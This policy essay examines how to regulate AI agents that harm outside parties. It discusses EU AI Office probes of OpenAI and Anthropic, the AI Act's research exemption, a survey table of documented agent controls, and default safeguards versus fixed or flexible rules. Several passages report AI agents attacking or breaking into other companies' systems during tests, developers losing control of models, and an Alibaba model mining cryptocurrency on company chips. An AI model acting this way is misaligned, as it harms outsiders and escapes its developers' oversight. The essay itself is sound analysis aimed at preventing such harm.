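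OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the European Commission's AI Office judged them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The new questions covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the office asked whether models run in environments they can't break out of. A victim such as Hugging Face has no practical way to demand that information before an attack. The Commission also called a special meeting of its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of models.

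On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. These could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. It had asked, among other things, whether the agents attacked any organisations based in the EU.

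The companies' best defence may be an exemption for research. The Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development of models "prior to their being placed on the market" or put into service. The attacks happened during tests, and OpenAI hadn't put the main model behind the July attack on the market. Lawyers who spoke to Euronews doubted that the Act covered these attacks.

One possible reply, suggested by Bloomberg's sources, is that the Commission could treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. This would be more convincing for a model already on sale, because the exemption's wording fits such a model less well.

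Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, argues that the Act can apply once a company puts an AI system to use internally, even if the company never sells it. The Act would then cover an agent that writes code for a developer's own staff. The argument is weaker for an agent that the developer is only testing, and the July attack came from a test.

The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI can argue that it meant to keep its agents in a simulated environment. If that argument succeeds, a developer that openly connects its test agents to the internet could have more legal duties than one that tries to isolate them and fails, even though the harm to the company whose servers the agents attack is the same. The exemption makes sense for experiments that stay inside a laboratory, but it removes protection for outsiders when the developer may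 have switched off a model's usual safeguards.

*EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, and even a 10% chance of paying that much would justify spending up to €60 million on prevention. Actual fines may be much lower. As with the UK's fines on device makers, none of the money would go to the victims.

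### What developers disclose about their agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed count of agent controls. It covers 30 widely used, general-purpose agents chosen from 95 candidates, and records 45 facts about each as of 31 December 2025. The facts come from public information such as manuals, demonstrations and company policies, and the researchers did not test whether the controls worked. Developers had four weeks to correct mistakes, but only four of the 30 entries drew substantive comments.

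| What developers document | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Confirmation before sensitive actions such as editing files or running commands | 3 |
| Confirmation only for high-risk steps such as log-ins and payments | 4 |
| Limits on the agent's permissions and tools | 8 |
| Isolation of the agent from other systems | 9 |
| Detailed record of the agent's actions | 10 |
| Way for the user to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
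| Stable identification that websites can check | 7 |
| Programme for reporting security flaws | 18 |
| Testing by an outside organisation | 3 |

The controls that developers document most often may not be the ones outsiders need. Twenty agents have a documented way for the user to stop them, but an outsider, such as a clinic, can't use it. Some business platforms only let the customer stop all agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment, so the customer might hesitate to act on one outsider's complaint. Browser agents that ask for approval tend to do so before log-ins and payments, which are the owner's main concerns.

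A programme for reporting security flaws is the closest thing here to a contact for complaints. It may be more useful to a researcher who finds a software fault than to someone whose booking has disappeared. The main findings include no figures for limits on requests to other people's websites.

Six of the 30 agents openly imitate ordinary human web traffic, which makes complaints harder. Only ChatGPT's agent signed its requests in the way the section on tracing describes.

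The Index can't show how many agents have controls that their developers never mention. Staufer and colleagues recorded "none found" when public documents said nothing and "none" only when they could confirm that something was missing. The 135 blanks among 240 entries on safety are therefore evidence of poor disclosure, and some of the agents may be better protected than they look. Conversely, a business customer may have switched off a control that the manual describes.

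A company can disclose a lot about a product's safety and still fail to contain its models. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only product with information for all eight safety entries, yet Anthropic's models broke into three companies during tests in 2026. Those tests didn't use the product's normal safeguards, so the disclosures may still be accurate, but the incidents show that buyers can learn little about a company's internal tests from its product documents.

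The Index also can't show whether controls have improved. Its *Further Details* reports that only nine entries stayed the same from the 2024 edition. The new edition predates the surge of interest in OpenClaw, the software behind the gym incident, and no published survey from 2026 seems to check which controls deployers have switched on. Outside tests would be better evidence than longer manuals, but someone would have to pay for them.

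### Controls that arrive switched on

Consumer agents tend to come with built-in safeguards. Staufer and colleagues found that platforms for businesses to build their own agents more often offer safeguards as options. Seven of the 13 business products had documented safeguards that customers could set up, but no documented isolation. A deployer worried about its own data may set up only the options that protect that data.

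HubSpot, which sells business software, is a partial exception. Its agents require approval by default when a customer sets them up, though they can run without it when an event triggers them automatically. They also work mostly with the customer's own databases, so they have fewer opportunities to harm strangers. The browser agent Comet has far more, because it visits other people's websites and continues without asking once the user gives it a task.

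Building a control once is much cheaper than leaving each customer to do it. Suppose 1,000 businesses use a platform and each would have to spend $200 to limit its agent's requests. The platform could build the limit once for $50,000 and charge each business $50. If the limit saves each business $20 and outsiders $500, as in the first section's example, it is worth buying at $200 only if the business has at least a 36% chance of having to cover outsiders' losses. At $50, a 6% chance is enough. If the platform switches the limit on for everyone, it also protects outsiders from the agents of businesses that would never have thought about adding one.

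Model developers can reach even more deployers, because almost all the agents in the Index depend on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. If those three trained their models to refuse to attack other people's systems, nearly every product built on them would benefit. OpenAI's later tests with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software provide some evidence that ordinary safeguards help. Anthropic also said that the safeguards on its publicly available models would have blocked the behaviour in its three incidents. Both findings come from the companies themselves.

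The security engineer Rescorla (2026) argues that it isn't practical to stop sophisticated users from misusing models. This is a good reason not to depend on refusals against determined criminals. The argument matters less for an owner like Bird, who wanted a gym class and didn't plan to attack anyone. Defaults work best for people who don't strongly want to remove them, which probably describes most deployers.

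As with routers, a maker will lose customers if its default interferes with legitimate work. Security firms need models that can examine attacks, as Hugging Face discovered when commercial models refused to help it. A sensible default would therefore let trusted users get an exception, and the developer would have to pay people to decide who qualifies.

### Fixed or flexible requirements

Under fixed requirements, every company must do the same thing, such as keep activity logs for a year or answer complaints within a day. A regulator can easily check compliance, and a company that complies knows its rivals have the same costs. The required measures can be technically simple. An ordinary firewall raised the alarm when one of Alibaba's models started using the company's chips to mine cryptocurrency. Anthropic had the records of its three incidents on its own servers, but it didn't find the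 earliest, from April, until late July. If a fixed rule had required it to review records every week, it would probably have found that incident sooner.

Justin Philip Flores, who runs a technology company, gives these examples in the CircleID article *AI Duties Are Being Written but the Protocol Layer Is Missing*. He wants governments to buy AI only from suppliers that use a standard protocol for checking and recording what models send out. He cites email as a precedent. A few large mail providers refused messages from senders that didn't follow certain technical rules, and the rest of the industry adopted the rules to keep reaching those providers' users. Flores has written such a protocol and declares his interest in it.

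The email comparison helps his case less than it seems to. Large mail providers were protecting their own users from incoming messages. A government that buys agents is on the sending side, so it would be using its bargaining power to protect other people's websites. It might do that as a public service, but a buyer can easily give way, as the US government did when cloud companies talked it out of requiring ingress filtering. Companies that protect many websites are more like the mail providers, since they could slow down or block agents that don't meet a standard.

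Flexible requirements set a general duty whose details depend on the agent. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), written with the Ada Lovelace Institute, proposes five levels of autonomy. The user would be responsible for most harm at the lower levels, but more of the liability would move to the developer at the highest, where an agent works with little human involvement. The proposal is based on British law on self-driving vehicles, under which the person inside no longer counts as the driver when the vehicle drives itself. It also includes compulsory logs and insurance that pays victims promptly.

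This would avoid imposing the same costs on an agent that tidies its owner's files and one that works across the web. But autonomy isn't a reliable measure of danger to strangers. The file-tidying agent might work alone all night without affecting anyone else, while a user could approve every step of a plan that floods a clinic with requests. Flexible duties to protect outsiders should also depend on how many outside systems an agent can reach and what it can change in them.

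Early standards could also make weak practice permanent. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) told financial institutions that by joining NIST's consultations early, they could help shape standards before government buyers and regulators started to use them. But a gym or a volunteer who maintains free software is unlikely to have a lawyer following NIST's deadlines, so the first standards will probably reflect what large deployers want and already do.

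Courts often look at industry standards to decide what counts as reasonable care. If a stranger sued a deployer, the deployer could cite its compliance with a standard that mostly protects owners. The court could still find the whole industry careless, as in the tugboat case, but the stranger would have a harder case. A standard can also become technically outdated. If lawmakers had written the 2025 drafts for signed web requests into law, companies could have complied with signatures that covered a website's name but not what the agent did there.

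Waiting for practice to mature also has drawbacks, because agents are already harming strangers and the makers of connected devices did little until the law required it. One compromise is to require a result without prescribing the method. For example, a rule could require that within an hour a complaint reach someone able to stop the agent, without specifying the software. This approach suits the simplest controls in the table, since a good contact for complaints will look much the same in five years. Rules on testing and containment need regular revision.

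Involving outsiders in drafting the standards would also help. The EU already pays organisations to represent consumers and small businesses in its standards work, and these organisations could also speak for the people and website owners whom agents affect.
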